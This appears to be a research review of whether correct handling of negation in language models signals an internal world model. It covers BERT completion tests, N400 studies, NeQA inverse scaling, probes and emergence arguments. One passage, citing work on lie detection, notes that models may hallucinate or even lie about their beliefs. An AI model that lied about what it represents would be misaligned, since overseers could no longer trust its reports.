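# Does Negation Handling Mark a Capability Threshold for Internal World Models?

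## Negation, truth and association, and what a threshold would be

Negation handling is a language model's ability to treat a statement and its denial as opposites. A model that accepts "A robin is a bird" should reject "A robin is not a bird". Small and early models often accept both. Larger and better-trained models make this mistake less often, but still make it. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent open and closed models, when given negated questions, repeated the answer to the original question in 37 to 71% of cases, such as "Madrid" for "What is not the capital of Spain?" The improvement with size has nonetheless suggested that a model which gets "not" right has gone beyond recording which words occur together and holds an internal picture of what is true. Whether that follows depends a good deal on what "threshold" means.

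### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a program that estimates which piece of text comes next. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) describes the standard design, the Transformer. The program splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, usually between 10 and 100, and each layer mixes information from other positions into each vector. After the last layer, the program converts the result into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To write a longer text, it picks one token, appends it to the input and runs again.

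Two kinds of number are at work here. Parameters, often billions of them, are the values that training sets and that then stay fixed from one input to the next. Activations are the vectors that the model computes for one particular input, at each position and each layer. The order of the computation matters for negation. As Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, explains, the activations at a position can draw on earlier positions but never on later ones, and the answer comes from the last position after the final layer. When such a model reads "A robin is not a bird", its activations at "not" cannot yet reflect the word "bird", so anything that represents the whole denial has to sit at "bird" or later. (Fill-in-the-blank models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, read in both directions.)

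Developers first train a model only to predict text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. The model usually learns to imitate example dialogues, then to produce the answers that people or other AI systems prefer.

Scale is a looser word than it looks. It can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training text, or the training compute that combines the two, and the usual estimate of compute is

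C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from a count in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Running the model forward over one token costs about two operations per parameter, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much again. The research group Epoch AI, in *Estimation*, uses the same rule, but for models that switch on only part of their network for each token it counts only the active part.

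The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models estimate that training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10²² operations, while training one with 600 million parameters on 36 trillion tokens takes about 1.3 × 10²³. The model with fewer parameters therefore uses more compute, so a claim that models handle negation correctly "at some scale" is incomplete without a stated measure of scale. The compute formula also doesn't account for training method, so two models with equal compute can differ in their post-training.

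### Why negation separates truth from association

Logicians treat "not" as an operator that makes a true statement false and a false one true, and that can apply to its own output, as in a double negation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) points out that every human language has such a device and that animal communication lacks it. Ordinary language adds complications, such as "Everybody didn't leave", which can mean either that nobody left or that not everybody did. Simple statements about a robin avoid such complications. An affirmative and negated pair consists of two statements that differ only in a negation word, so that exactly one of them is true. A statement's polarity is whether it is affirmative or negated.

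Association is how strongly two ideas go together in text, whatever a sentence says about them. "Robin" and "bird" are strongly associated, while "robin" and "tree" are less so. Combining truth or falsehood with strong or weak association gives four statements.

| | … bird (strong association) | … tree (weak association) |
|---|---|---|
| A robin is a … | true | false |
| A robin is not a … | false | true |

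*What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) used this design to test a language model, with 72 sentences built from the nouns in Fischler and colleagues' 1983 experiment on human readers. In the table, association depends only on the column, while truth also depends on the row. The two agree in the top row and disagree in the bottom row.

Suppose a system accepts a statement whenever the association is strong and rejects it otherwise. It gets every affirmative item right and every negated item wrong, so it averages 50% over the whole table, the same as random guessing. Affirmative and negated items therefore have to be scored separately to distinguish a system that guesses from one that is consistently wrong on negated items.

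Real models come close to this imaginary system if we look only at the probabilities they assign to text. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared the truth of simple statements with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, gave them. The correlation was 0.85 for statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France". It was −0.63 for the same statements with "not", because the model still gave France the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". For statements about the English meanings of Spanish words, the correlation was 0.95 without "not" and −0.89 with it.

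An ordinary explanation, which Ettinger gave Quanta Magazine in *Chatbots Don't Know What Stuff Isn't*, is that "robin" and "bird" are likely to predict one another because they occur together so often. The way people use negation adds to the effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people normally deny things that somebody has considered or might plausibly think, so "The whale is not a fish" is a much more natural remark than "The whale is not a bird". Training on such text therefore rewards predicting related words after "is not a".

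Human readers show something similar for a fraction of a second. Fischler and colleagues measured the N400, an electrical brain response about 400 milliseconds after a word that is larger when the word fits its context poorly. According to *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge*, the response was larger for the true sentence "A bee is not a truck" than for the false "A bee is not an insect". It depended on how related the two nouns were, regardless of the "not", even while participants were judging whether the sentences were true. People can evidently judge truth even when one of their brain responses follows association.

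The bottom row of the table is also relevant to studies that look inside models. Researchers often train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read some property of the world from a model's activations, and take success as a sign that the model represents that property. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated several such studies with static word vectors in place of activations. A static vector is a fixed list of numbers that summarises which other words a given word occurs with, and a name or sentence is represented by the average of its words' vectors. These averages predicted the coordinates of places and the death years of historical figures with an R² of 0.42 to 0.59, where 1 is perfect, and separated descriptions of pain from matched controls well. The language models did clearly better on several tests, but word association alone was enough to recover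 much of what had been taken as evidence of a world model.

Negated items are harder to explain away like this. Inserting "not" changes the average word vector for "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is a tree" in the same way, so any linear score that ranks the bird sentence higher will still do so after the insertion, when the order should reverse. A linear probe on averaged word vectors therefore cannot get both the affirmative and negated pairs right, and a model that does must be combining the words in some richer way.

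### The argument from negation to a world model

Claiming that this richer way involves a picture of the world goes a step further. A world model here is an internal representation of how things are, which the language model uses to produce its output and which is more than a record of which words go together. The argument has the following steps.

1. To handle a negated statement correctly, a model must represent what is stated apart from whether it is true.
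2. To reach a verdict on a statement represented in that way, the model needs something to evaluate it against. Association will not serve, since it gives the wrong verdict on every negated item, so the model needs a representation of how things are.
3. Correct negation appears when that representation appears, and not long afterwards.
4. Therefore the onset of correct negation marks the onset of a world model.

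Informal versions of the argument tend to leave out step 3, but the conclusion depends on it. Steps 1 and 2 alone would show only that a world model is present by the time the system handles negation correctly. The world model might have been there long before, while some other obstacle kept the answers wrong.

Step 1 goes back to Frege (1919), who argued in *Negation* that grasping a thought and judging it true are separate acts. Someone who asks whether three is greater than five has grasped a thought without asserting it, and an indirect proof uses a thought that turns out to be false. Negation needs the same separation because, as Frege wrote, "I cannot negate what is not there." He gives less support for step 2, since he also held that we may pass from a thought to its opposite without asking which of them is true. The need for something to evaluate against must then come from having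 to judge whether the thought is true, since forming the denial does not require it.

The conclusion also needs a standard for what counts as a world model, and the most explicit one comes from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "world model". They start from a world W, an observation process α that turns the world into input data, and the part of the network, f₁, that turns the data into activations. The activations contain a world model if some simple function g, for example a linear one, recovers from them a simplified picture of the world:

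φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α,

where φ is the simple function that maps the world straight onto that picture. In words, observing the world, running the network and applying g gives the same result as simplifying the world directly. For the robin, the picture might contain no more than which animals belong to which category. The model counts as learned only if no equally simple function could have recovered the picture from the raw input, a condition that matters because statistics of word co-occurrence already contain rough linear maps of geography and social structure.

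This standard concerns a network's internals, so perfect performance alone does not meet it. Li and colleagues observe that a lookup table could predict every next board state in tic-tac-toe, but that it would be unhelpful to say the table had a model of the game. Similarly, a rule that reversed the association score whenever "not" appeared would fill in the robin table correctly. Inferring a world model from correct answers therefore requires inferring internals from behaviour, and "threshold" can refer to either.

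### Three readings of the threshold claim

**(a) An accuracy threshold** would be a jump in accuracy on negated items at some scale. This reading comes from *Beyond Positive Scaling* (Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023), which reported that the ability to tell negated questions from the originals follows an S-shaped curve with an "emergent transition point", whose position depends on the prompt and the model family. Before that point, models give the same answer to both questions. An ability is normally called "emergent" if models perform at random up to a certain scale and well above random after it, a definition by Wei and colleagues that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats. Negation differs because a model that follows association starts below chance.

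The scoring method can produce apparent jumps in ability. In *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an underlying score grows smoothly with scale s, as in z = a log s + b, but an answer counts as a success only when z exceeds a fixed cut-off τ. Measured success therefore jumps from 0 to 1 even though the underlying score changes smoothly. Suppose that, after "A robin is not a", the log-probability of "tree" minus that of "bird" is −1.5 in a small model and rises by 1 with every tenfold increase in compute. The model gets the item wrong at −1.5 and −0.5, then right from 0.5 onward. If most items cross zero at about the same compute, the whole benchmark will seem to show a sudden gain in ability.

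Evidence for an accuracy threshold would therefore be a sharp bend that remains when researchers plot the log-probabilities themselves, and that occurs at a similar scale across prompts, model families and kinds of negation. A smooth curve, or a bend that moves whenever the prompt changes, would count against a threshold. The curve will not necessarily be smooth. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites work by Du and colleagues in which some abilities appeared only once a model's prediction error in pre-training fell below a certain level, even on continuous measures.

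**(b) A representation threshold** would be a change in the model's activations. Marks and Tegmark proposed that linear representations of truth "emerge with scale", and that mid-sized models may instead represent something like "close association". Their claim is about a truth direction, meaning a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones. At the threshold, a truth direction that works for both affirmative and negated statements should appear. Below it, models would have at most a polarity-dependent direction, which sorts affirmative statements correctly and negated ones in reverse.

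The natural test is to fit a probe on affirmative statements alone and apply it to negated ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is perfectly inverted. If AUROC on negated statements rose from near 0 to near 1 at some model size, that would support the threshold claim, more so if shifting activations along the probe's direction also changed the model's answers. A probe that worked equally well in the smallest models would be evidence against a threshold. If the probe stayed inverted even in the largest models, that would be evidence against the truth representation itself.

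Accuracy does not settle this question in either direction. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that open models that often answer negated questions incorrectly still contain components that process negation correctly. A representation threshold could therefore lie well below the accuracy threshold.

**(c) A belief threshold.** The most ambitious reading is that, above some scale, we can rely on a model's internal truth signals as its beliefs. Here, a belief is an internal state that tracks truth, coheres with the model's other such states and guides its output; the term implies nothing about consciousness. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* argues that asking a model what it believes is not enough, because models hallucinate and may even lie. A trustworthy internal signal would avoid this problem. The paper also treats whether language models have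 beliefs at all as a largely empirical question.

Support for the claim would require several results together. The signal should classify a statement and its negation oppositely, on topics not used to fit the probe. Its classification of "A robin is a bird" should be consistent with its classification of "A robin is an animal". Changing the signal should change the model's later output, and all of these results should be absent below the proposed scale and present above it. Evidence against the claim would include signals that reverse when a statement is reworded, signals that follow what people commonly say where that differs from what is true, and accurate signals that don't affect the model's answers. Laubrock could decode the truth of negated statements almost perfectly from every model in the study, including several base models whose own answers did not use this information.

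## Sentence-completion tests taken from psycholinguistics

Psychologists wrote sentences like "A robin is not a bird" decades before language models existed, to study how soon a reader's brain takes "not" into account. Their results complicate any conclusion about models, because part of the human response to these sentences also favors the false completion over the true one.

### Negation in human readers

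The N400 is a negative swing in scalp voltage that begins about 300 milliseconds after a word appears. Kutas and Hillyard reported it in 1980 using sentences such as "He spread the warm bread with socks". The swing was larger for stranger endings and absent when the last word made sense but appeared in larger type, so it responds to meaning rather than to surprise in general. *Neuropragmatics* summarises the current interpretation, which is that the size of the N400 reflects the effort of retrieving a word's meaning from long-term memory and fitting it to the context.

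Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983), in *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*, showed participants each sentence in three pieces ("A sparrow", "is not", "a vehicle") and had them press a button to mark it true or false. According to *Dogs Cannot Bark*, they had less than a second to decide. The N400 followed the association between the nouns, regardless of "not". Response times in such tasks usually show a similar pattern, with people taking longer over false affirmative statements than over true ones, but longer over true negated statements than over false ones.

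Fischler and colleagues explained both patterns with a two-step model, in which the reader represents "A sparrow is not a vehicle" as

false [ is a (sparrow, vehicle) ].

The reader first compares the statement being negated with general knowledge, which produces a mismatch, and only then applies the negation. The N400 occurs during the first step. The crossover also appears when participants are not asked to judge truth. *The Role of Predictability During Negation Processing in Truth-Value Judgment Tasks* describes an experiment by Kaup and colleagues in which participants read sentences such as "The star is not above the plus" and only had to say whether the sentence had mentioned the objects in a picture. They still responded faster when the negated sentence was false than when it was true.

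However, hardly anybody would say "A robin is not a tree". In *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008) tested whether this oddness explained the result. They wrote 320 sets of four sentences and had 30 students rate them for truth and naturalness. They kept the 120 sets with the most natural true negations, such as "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous", and the 120 with the least natural, such as "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous". Raters accepted both kinds as true, but the natural ones averaged 3.90 out of 5 for naturalness and the unnatural ones 1.93. In the main experiment, 24 students read the sentences word by word and were not asked to judge them.

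In the natural sets, false words produced a larger N400 than true words, and negation did not detectably change this effect. In the unnatural sets, false words produced a larger N400 only in affirmative sentences; in negated sentences, true and false words produced similar responses. Neither kind of sentence reproduced the reversal that Fischler and colleagues had found. Nieuwland and Kuperberg suspect that this is partly because "robin" is much closer to "bird" than to "tree", while "safe" and "dangerous" differ less in how closely they relate to bulletproof vests. The two experiments also differed in task, word position and presentation speed, and the later one does not rule out two-step processing in some circumstances.

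The N400 did not change with negation in the University of Delaware's *Informative Use of Negation*, even though the negation was useful. Participants guessed the meanings of invented words, and a sentence such as "A crilge is not a fish" could correct a wrong guess.

### The same sentences given to BERT

Ettinger chose these items because the N400 results suggested that they would be hard for models to predict correctly. Two versions of BERT, with 110 million and 340 million parameters, had to fill in the last word. Because "A robin is not a ___" has countless true endings, Ettinger checked whether the true word ("tree") got a higher probability than the false one ("bird"), rather than whether the top answer was the expected one. The 18 subject nouns give 18 comparisons each for affirmative and negated sentences. Ettinger added 16 items from Nieuwland and Kuperberg, some natural and some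 not. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the true word got the higher probability.

| Items | BERT-base, affirmative | BERT-base, negated | BERT-large, affirmative | BERT-large, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A robin is (not) a …" | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Natural sentences | 62.5 | 87.5 | 75 | 100 |
| Less natural sentences | 75 | 0 | 75 | 0 |

A system that followed association alone would get the scores in the first row. If we treat the items as independent, a system that guessed would get all 18 negated items wrong only about once in 260,000 tries. With only 18 comparisons, though, the true success rate on sentences of this kind could be as high as about 15%.

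The models do much better on the natural sentences, where their results appear to match the human pattern. Ettinger doubts that naturalness itself explains this, and thinks it more likely that such sentences are more common in the training text. The detailed results support this explanation. Both models did better on natural negated sentences than on natural affirmative ones, which would be odd if their predictions depended on whether a sentence was true, but not if they had learned common phrases like "isn't very easy". BERT-large's top five words after "A fast food dinner on a first date is very" included "nice", "good" and "romantic", and so did its top five after "isn't very". With so few items, though, a single sentence changes these percentages a good deal.

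Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, built a larger test by inserting "not" or a similar word into LAMA, a collection of fill-in-the-blank facts, producing 42,867 negated sentences. BERT-large ranked "fly" first after both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot", with a slightly higher probability after "cannot". It also completed "Platonism is not named after" with "Plato". Negation hardly changed its ranking of the whole vocabulary. The correlation between the rankings with and without negation was above 0.84 for six of the eight groups of facts. In most groups, adding "not" changed the ranking less than replacing the person in the sentence with someone else.

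Kassner and Schütze concluded that such models largely fail to learn what negation means. Their results look less severe when only the top answer is considered. In seven of the eight groups, BERT-large changed its top answer more than half the time when the sentence was negated. Some of the new answers were sensible, such as "Ferrari" for "Lexus is not owned by", but a changed answer can still be false.

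### What changed with more items

*Larger Probes Tell a Different Story* (Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky, 2023) extended the 18 pairs of robin sentences to 770 pairs by filling in a template, and added another 750 pairs written with GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model family with up to 175 billion parameters. The paper tested 22 models, and the table compares four of them on the original pairs and the template set. "Accuracy" is the share of affirmative sentences for which the expected category was among the model's top five answers. "Sensitivity" is the share of pairs in which adding "not" changed the top answer.

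| Model | Accuracy, 18 pairs | Accuracy, 770 pairs | Sensitivity, 18 pairs | Sensitivity, 770 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 100 | 58.4 | 16.7 | 53.5 |
| BERT-large | 100 | 65.1 | 33.3 | 53.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 94.4 | 63.4 | 50.0 | 64.5 |
| GPT-3 | 94.4 | 65.9 | 100 | 100 |

BERT's perfect score on affirmative sentences evidently depended partly on the choice of nouns. Some of the drop comes from the test itself, since human annotators' first answers matched the expected category only 58.5% of the time on the template set. Sensitivity rose, so the original items had understated BERT's sensitivity to "not". However, this measure counts any change, including one from "bird" to "robin". Shivagunde and colleagues did not repeat Ettinger's comparison of true and false words on the negated sentences, so their larger sets neither confirm nor overturn the 0%.

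The original 18 pairs are nearly useless for ranking models. The chance of detecting a real difference between the two best models was 1% with those pairs, close to 100% with the pairs that GPT-3 wrote, and only 4% with the template set. A threshold claim depends on comparisons between models, so this weakness matters more for such a claim than for Ettinger's finding about BERT.

### "Few" and the pull of typical words

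Michaelov and Bergen (2022) applied the same approach to words like "few", which come close to a negation, and found that larger models did worse. Gupta (2023), in *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models*, describes their method and reanalyses their data. The 960 sentences come from a human N400 study by Urbach and Kutas, and combine 120 phrases such as "postmen carry" with a quantifier and a typical or untypical ending, as in "Few postmen carry mail" and "Few postmen carry oil". The models ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The score uses surprisal,

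S(w) = −log p(w | preceding words),

which is high for improbable words. A model got a "few" item right if "oil" had a lower surprisal than "mail".

Gupta deleted the quantifiers and scored the bare phrases the same way. The curves looked almost identical, so the score had mostly been measuring how typical the words were and hardly reflected "few". A numerical example shows how this makes accuracy fall as models get larger. Let T be the log-probability of "mail" minus that of "oil" without a quantifier, and let s be how much "few" reduces this gap. The model gets the item right only if s is greater than T. Suppose a small model has T = 1 and s = 1.2, while a large one has T = 4 and s = 3. The large model responds far more strongly to "few" but still gets the item wrong, because it has also learned much better that postmen carry mail.

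Gupta therefore compared the probability of the same word after different quantifiers. "Mail" should be less probable after "few" than after "most", and "oil" should be more probable. Larger models did better on this measure, but even the best, the largest GPT-3, reached only about 61%. On another measure, performance on "most" got worse as models grew. Whether size helps or hurts therefore depends heavily on the measure used.

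The same arithmetic applies to Ettinger's robin item. BERT gets the negated version right only if "not" shifts its predictions enough to make "tree" more probable than "bird". A model could lower the probability of "bird" after every "not" and still score 0%.

### Likely text and true text

Even a perfect score of this kind would not measure truth directly, because a next-word probability estimates what a writer will put next. Even a predictor with complete knowledge of birds would give "tree" a low probability after "A robin is not a", because few people write that. Some write "bird of prey", which makes the sentence true even though it starts with "bird", the supposedly false word. Ettinger ruled out such longer completions by placing a full stop after the blank, but this helps only with models like BERT that use the text on both sides of the blank.

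Models also see few true negated facts in training, Kassner told Quanta Magazine, because people give their date of birth but don't list the dates on which they were not born. Singh, Goel and colleagues add in *Probing Negation in Language Models* that "The boy was born in America" and "The boy was not born in America" can both be correct, since different documents can be about different boys. A model that learns to predict both sentences learns that the same word can follow with or without "not".

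The probability a model assigns to a sentence can also fail to reflect properties other than truth, such as grammaticality. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) found that most of the models did not assign lower probability to ungrammatical sentences than to grammatical but odd ones.

The human experiments support the same conclusion. Gupta cites work in which GPT-3's surprisal was the best single predictor of the N400, so a next-word probability seems closer to that early brain response than to the judgment participants then give by pressing a button. People can judge truth correctly while their N400 follows association. So although Ettinger's 0% is accurate for BERT's predictions, we cannot conclude from it that BERT has no representation of what is true. High scores on natural negations are no better evidence that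 it has one, because familiarity with common phrases could produce them.

### Tests in which the likely word is also the true one

Some tests avoid the conflict by supplying the relevant facts themselves. In *Context Matters*, Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022) argued that "Birds cannot fly" is a good sentence in the right setting, for instance in front of some ostriches, and that models fail on isolated sentences because nothing indicates which setting applies. They used short passages like "Jessica is an architect who doesn't like to sail. However, she does like to ___", where "sail" would be both false and a strange thing to write. To make the test hard, they chose verbs to which the model gave a high probability for that name and profession. Their best model, a RoBERTa-large with extra training on 315,000 Wikipedia sentences, repeated the verb in about 8% of cases after a negated first sentence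 and 52% after an affirmative one. They took this as good evidence that missing context had caused the failures on isolated sentences.

*The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (Kletz, Amsili and Candito, 2023) reran the experiment and reached a less favorable conclusion. The affirmative passages read "tries to sail as often as possible", so they differed from the negated ones by more than the word "not", and words like "however" and "really" gave further hints. BERT-large wrongly repeated the verb in 3.3% of plain negated passages, but in 73.6% of those with "really" in the second sentence. It also repeated the verb in only 24.6% of the plain affirmative passages, so its avoidance of the verb after a negation is weak evidence that it understood the negation.

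In their revised test, they start from passages such as "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to ___" and keep only those in which the model repeats the verb. They then add a negation to one of the sentences, which should stop the repetition. As controls, they add negations to both sentences or insert "very" in place of "not", and the repetition should remain. Of the two BERT and two RoBERTa models, only RoBERTa-large came reasonably close to the expected pattern. The negation had little effect on BERT-base. It did affect BERT-large, but that model failed the controls. All four models still ranked the verb ruled out by the negation first in a substantial number of passages.

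These failures are harder to excuse because the passages sound natural, they require no knowledge of the world, and a person with time to think would be unlikely to write that Jessica is happy to do what she dislikes. The difference between the two large models also matters for what "scale" should mean in a threshold claim. RoBERTa-large has nearly the same design and number of parameters as BERT-large, but its developers trained it for longer and on about ten times as much text.

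Kassner and Schütze also trained a BERT from scratch on text they wrote themselves. The sentences paired 200 invented subjects with ten pairs of opposite adjectives, half of them affirmative and half negated, and all were true in a small made-up world. If a subject "is good", it also "is not bad". BERT reproduced about 90% of the sentences it had seen but only 20% of those it had to infer. It did equally badly on affirmative and negated sentences, so the difficulty lay in drawing the inference, not just in the word "not". After further training to classify sentences as true or false, it classified every unseen sentence correctly. The network could therefore learn how negation affects truth in this toy language, but learning to predict words had not been enough, even with plenty of negated examples.

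All of these models date from 2022 or earlier, and the closest recent tests use a different format, but they still show the pull of association. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025) told models "do not mention X" and found that X became more accessible immediately afterwards, as happens when people try not to think of something. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports a weaker effect. A forbidden concept was easier to recover from the activations than an absent one but harder than one that the text simply mentioned. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) finds that wording still matters too, with accuracy differing dramatically depending on whether the same negation appears as a prefix or as "not".

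The objection about likely text is weaker for today's assistants, because post-training rewards good answers and not just probable ones. It still applies to base models, and Laubrock found one whose answers ranked true negated statements below false ones until post-training corrected this. Yet in tests by Yoon and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer to 52% of negated questions and Claude Sonnet 5 to about 40%. Across the open models in the study, repetition was more common when the model had been more confident of the original answer, although knowing that Madrid is the capital of Spain should make it easier to rule Madrid out. The objection about naturalness remains, because "What is not the capital of Spain?" is about as odd as "A robin is not a tree."

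## How accuracy on negated questions changes with model size

When a model chooses between two given answers, it matters less than in sentence completion whether anybody would naturally write the true one. Zhang and colleagues built NeQA, a set of 1,718 two-choice questions, to find out how accuracy on negated questions changes with model size. Larger models usually do better on benchmarks, but on NeQA many did worse, and accuracy recovered only in a few of the most capable. The idea of an accuracy threshold rests on this fall and recovery, but much of the pattern follows from simple arithmetic, whether or not models learn to use "not" suddenly.

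### The NeQA questions

About 1,200 of the questions come from the negated facts that Kassner and Schütze compiled, and 500 come from OpenBookQA, a collection of multiple-choice science questions. Zhang and colleagues negated each question and kept two options, the original answer and a wrong one, which became the correct answer. For example, "Pushing on a pedal is an example of" has the answer "force", so the answer to "Pushing on a pedal isn't an example of" is "speed". Random guessing gets 50%. The OpenBookQA questions use six kinds of negation, including "isn't", "does not cause", "cannot", prefixes as in "unable", and an instruction to choose the wrong answer.

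Some of the questions are strange, such as "Child does not want?", where the right choice is "marriage" and the wrong one is "love". People can still answer them. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) used a version with 300 OpenBookQA questions, made by adding "not" after "is", and crowdworkers agreed with the answer key on 98% of the questions they checked.

Zhang and colleagues ran their main experiments on only 100 questions, drawn from the parts of NeQA where larger models had clearly done better on the original versions. This selection makes the effect of negation easier to see, but the resulting curves may not apply to negated questions in general. With 100 questions, an accuracy near 50% also has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

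### Below chance, then a partial recovery

McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to find tasks on which performance falls as models grow. NeQA was one of 11 winners among 99 entries. A typical NeQA question was "A beagle is not a type of ___?", with the options "dog" and "pigeon". They tested models from several series, trained with about 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations.

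The smallest models scored about 50%. Beyond roughly 10²² training operations, accuracy fell below 50% in many series, including GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and all the Anthropic models in the study. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, falling and then recovering, in a series of GPT-3 models that OpenAI had trained further on highly rated answers. Most other series were still getting worse at their largest size. The figure of 10²² is only a rough guide because series differ in their ratio of parameters to training text, which McKenzie and colleagues warn can make comparisons by compute misleading.

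McKenzie and colleagues think that small models scored 50% because they could not follow the question format and answered more or less at random. Their score therefore does not mean that they handle negation half the time. Random answering would also explain why they did so much better than BERT, a smaller model than most of them, which got every negated robin sentence wrong. BERT only had to fill in a word, and the association between "robin" and "bird" was enough to produce the wrong one. On NeQA, association can mislead a model only once the model can connect its knowledge to the letters "A" and "B". The drop at 10²² operations therefore probably marks the point at which models learned to answer multiple-choice questions, not a loss of any ability to handle "not".

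Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested larger models on the same task in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*. Google's PaLM had up to 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. The table shows its percentage accuracy on NeQA. The second and third rows use the same solved example, but in the third row the example includes step-by-step reasoning, and the model writes out its own reasoning before answering.

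| Prompt | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 |
| One solved example | 53.7 | 54.7 | 32.7 | 61.7 |
| One solved example with reasoning | 53.7 | 52.7 | 69.3 | 89.0 |

Wei and colleagues classify the first row as U-shaped. With 300 questions, the rise from 29% to 40% is probably not due to chance. But 40% is still worse than guessing, and McKenzie and colleagues point out that the smallest PaLM model scored higher. The largest model was still making the same mistake, but less often. The bottom row has no dip, although it uses the same 62-billion-parameter model that scored 29% in the first row.

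Both papers explain the dip with a "distractor task", an easier task that resembles the real one. In this case, the distractor task is to answer the question as if "not" were absent. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized ones do the easier task well and so get the real one wrong, and large ones may manage the real task. Wei and colleagues call this explanation speculative, but it leads to a way of measuring the two abilities separately.

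### Two abilities in one score

Zhang and colleagues split NeQA into two tasks, answering the original question and recognising that the negated version is different. They report that accuracy on the first rises roughly linearly with scale, while accuracy on the second follows the S-shaped curve mentioned earlier, staying at chance and then rising steeply.

A simplified model with two options shows how these combine. Let q be the chance that the model would choose the right answer to the original question, and let n be the chance that it applies the negation and switches to the other option. If the two are independent, then

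accuracy = qn + (1 − q)(1 − n).

The first term covers cases in which the model gets the original question right and reverses its answer for the negated version. The second covers cases in which it gets the original question wrong and ignores "not", so the two mistakes produce a correct answer. Three hypothetical models illustrate the result.

| | q | n | Accuracy on negated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
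| Small model | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Medium model | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Large model | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.905 |

The medium model scores far below the small one, even though it knows much more and also applies negation slightly more often. The reason is easier to see if we rearrange the formula:

accuracy − ½ = 2(q − ½)(n − ½).

When n is below one half, every gain in knowledge lowers the score. Accuracy below chance can therefore be a sign of more knowledge, and a model whose accuracy falls from 50% to 18% has not necessarily become worse at anything.

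The formula also shows that a U-shaped curve does not require a sudden change. Suppose that as models grow, q rises linearly from 0.5 to 1 and n rises linearly from 0 to 1. Accuracy starts at 50%, falls to about 44% a quarter of the way along, returns to 50% at the halfway point and ends at 100%. A late, steep rise in n would deepen the dip but is not needed to produce it, so evidence for a threshold has to come from n itself, not from the shape of the NeQA curve.

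Zhang and colleagues' measurements allow a rough check. The table covers five models from OpenAI's GPT-3 Text Series, which had extra training to follow instructions and match human preferences. Zhang and colleagues rescale the score for telling the questions apart to n, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect score. The last column applies the formula to the first two.

| Model | Original questions right (%) | Negated and original told apart (%) | Negated questions right (%) | Formula's prediction (%) |
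|---|---|---|---|---|
| babbage | 47 | 49 | 53 | 53 |
| curie | 51 | 50 | 48 | 49 |
| davinci | 88 | 51 | 31 | 14 |
| davinci-v2 | 94 | 95 | 56 | 85 |
| davinci-v3 | 95 | 99 | 71 | 93 |

The formula gets the direction of each change right but exaggerates both the dip and the recovery. Zhang and colleagues say it is meant to explain trends rather than predict exact scores. In the most informative row, davinci-v2 told the two kinds of question apart 95% of the time but answered only 56% of the negated ones correctly, so recognising a negation and using it to choose an answer are at least partly separate abilities.

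The jump in the table is also hard to attribute to size. The score for telling questions apart rises from 51% to 95% between davinci and davinci-v2, but davinci-v2 is a later version of davinci, not the next size up. The original GPT-3 models are a cleaner test of size, and their evidence for an S-curve is weak. Babbage, curie and davinci told the questions apart 50%, 22% and 53% of the time. With a hint in the prompt, the scores were 50%, 46% and 83%, which looks like a late rise. But there is no model between curie, with 6.7 billion parameters, and davinci, with 175 billion, so a gradual improvement would look the same as a sudden one.

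### Whether the jump comes from the scoring

Even a curve with more points could mislead. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that sudden gains often come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all five of its tokens are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p and the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 0.6 to 0.8 to 0.95, whole-answer accuracy rises from 8% to 33% to 77%. On a graph this looks like a sudden new ability, although accuracy on each token has improved steadily.

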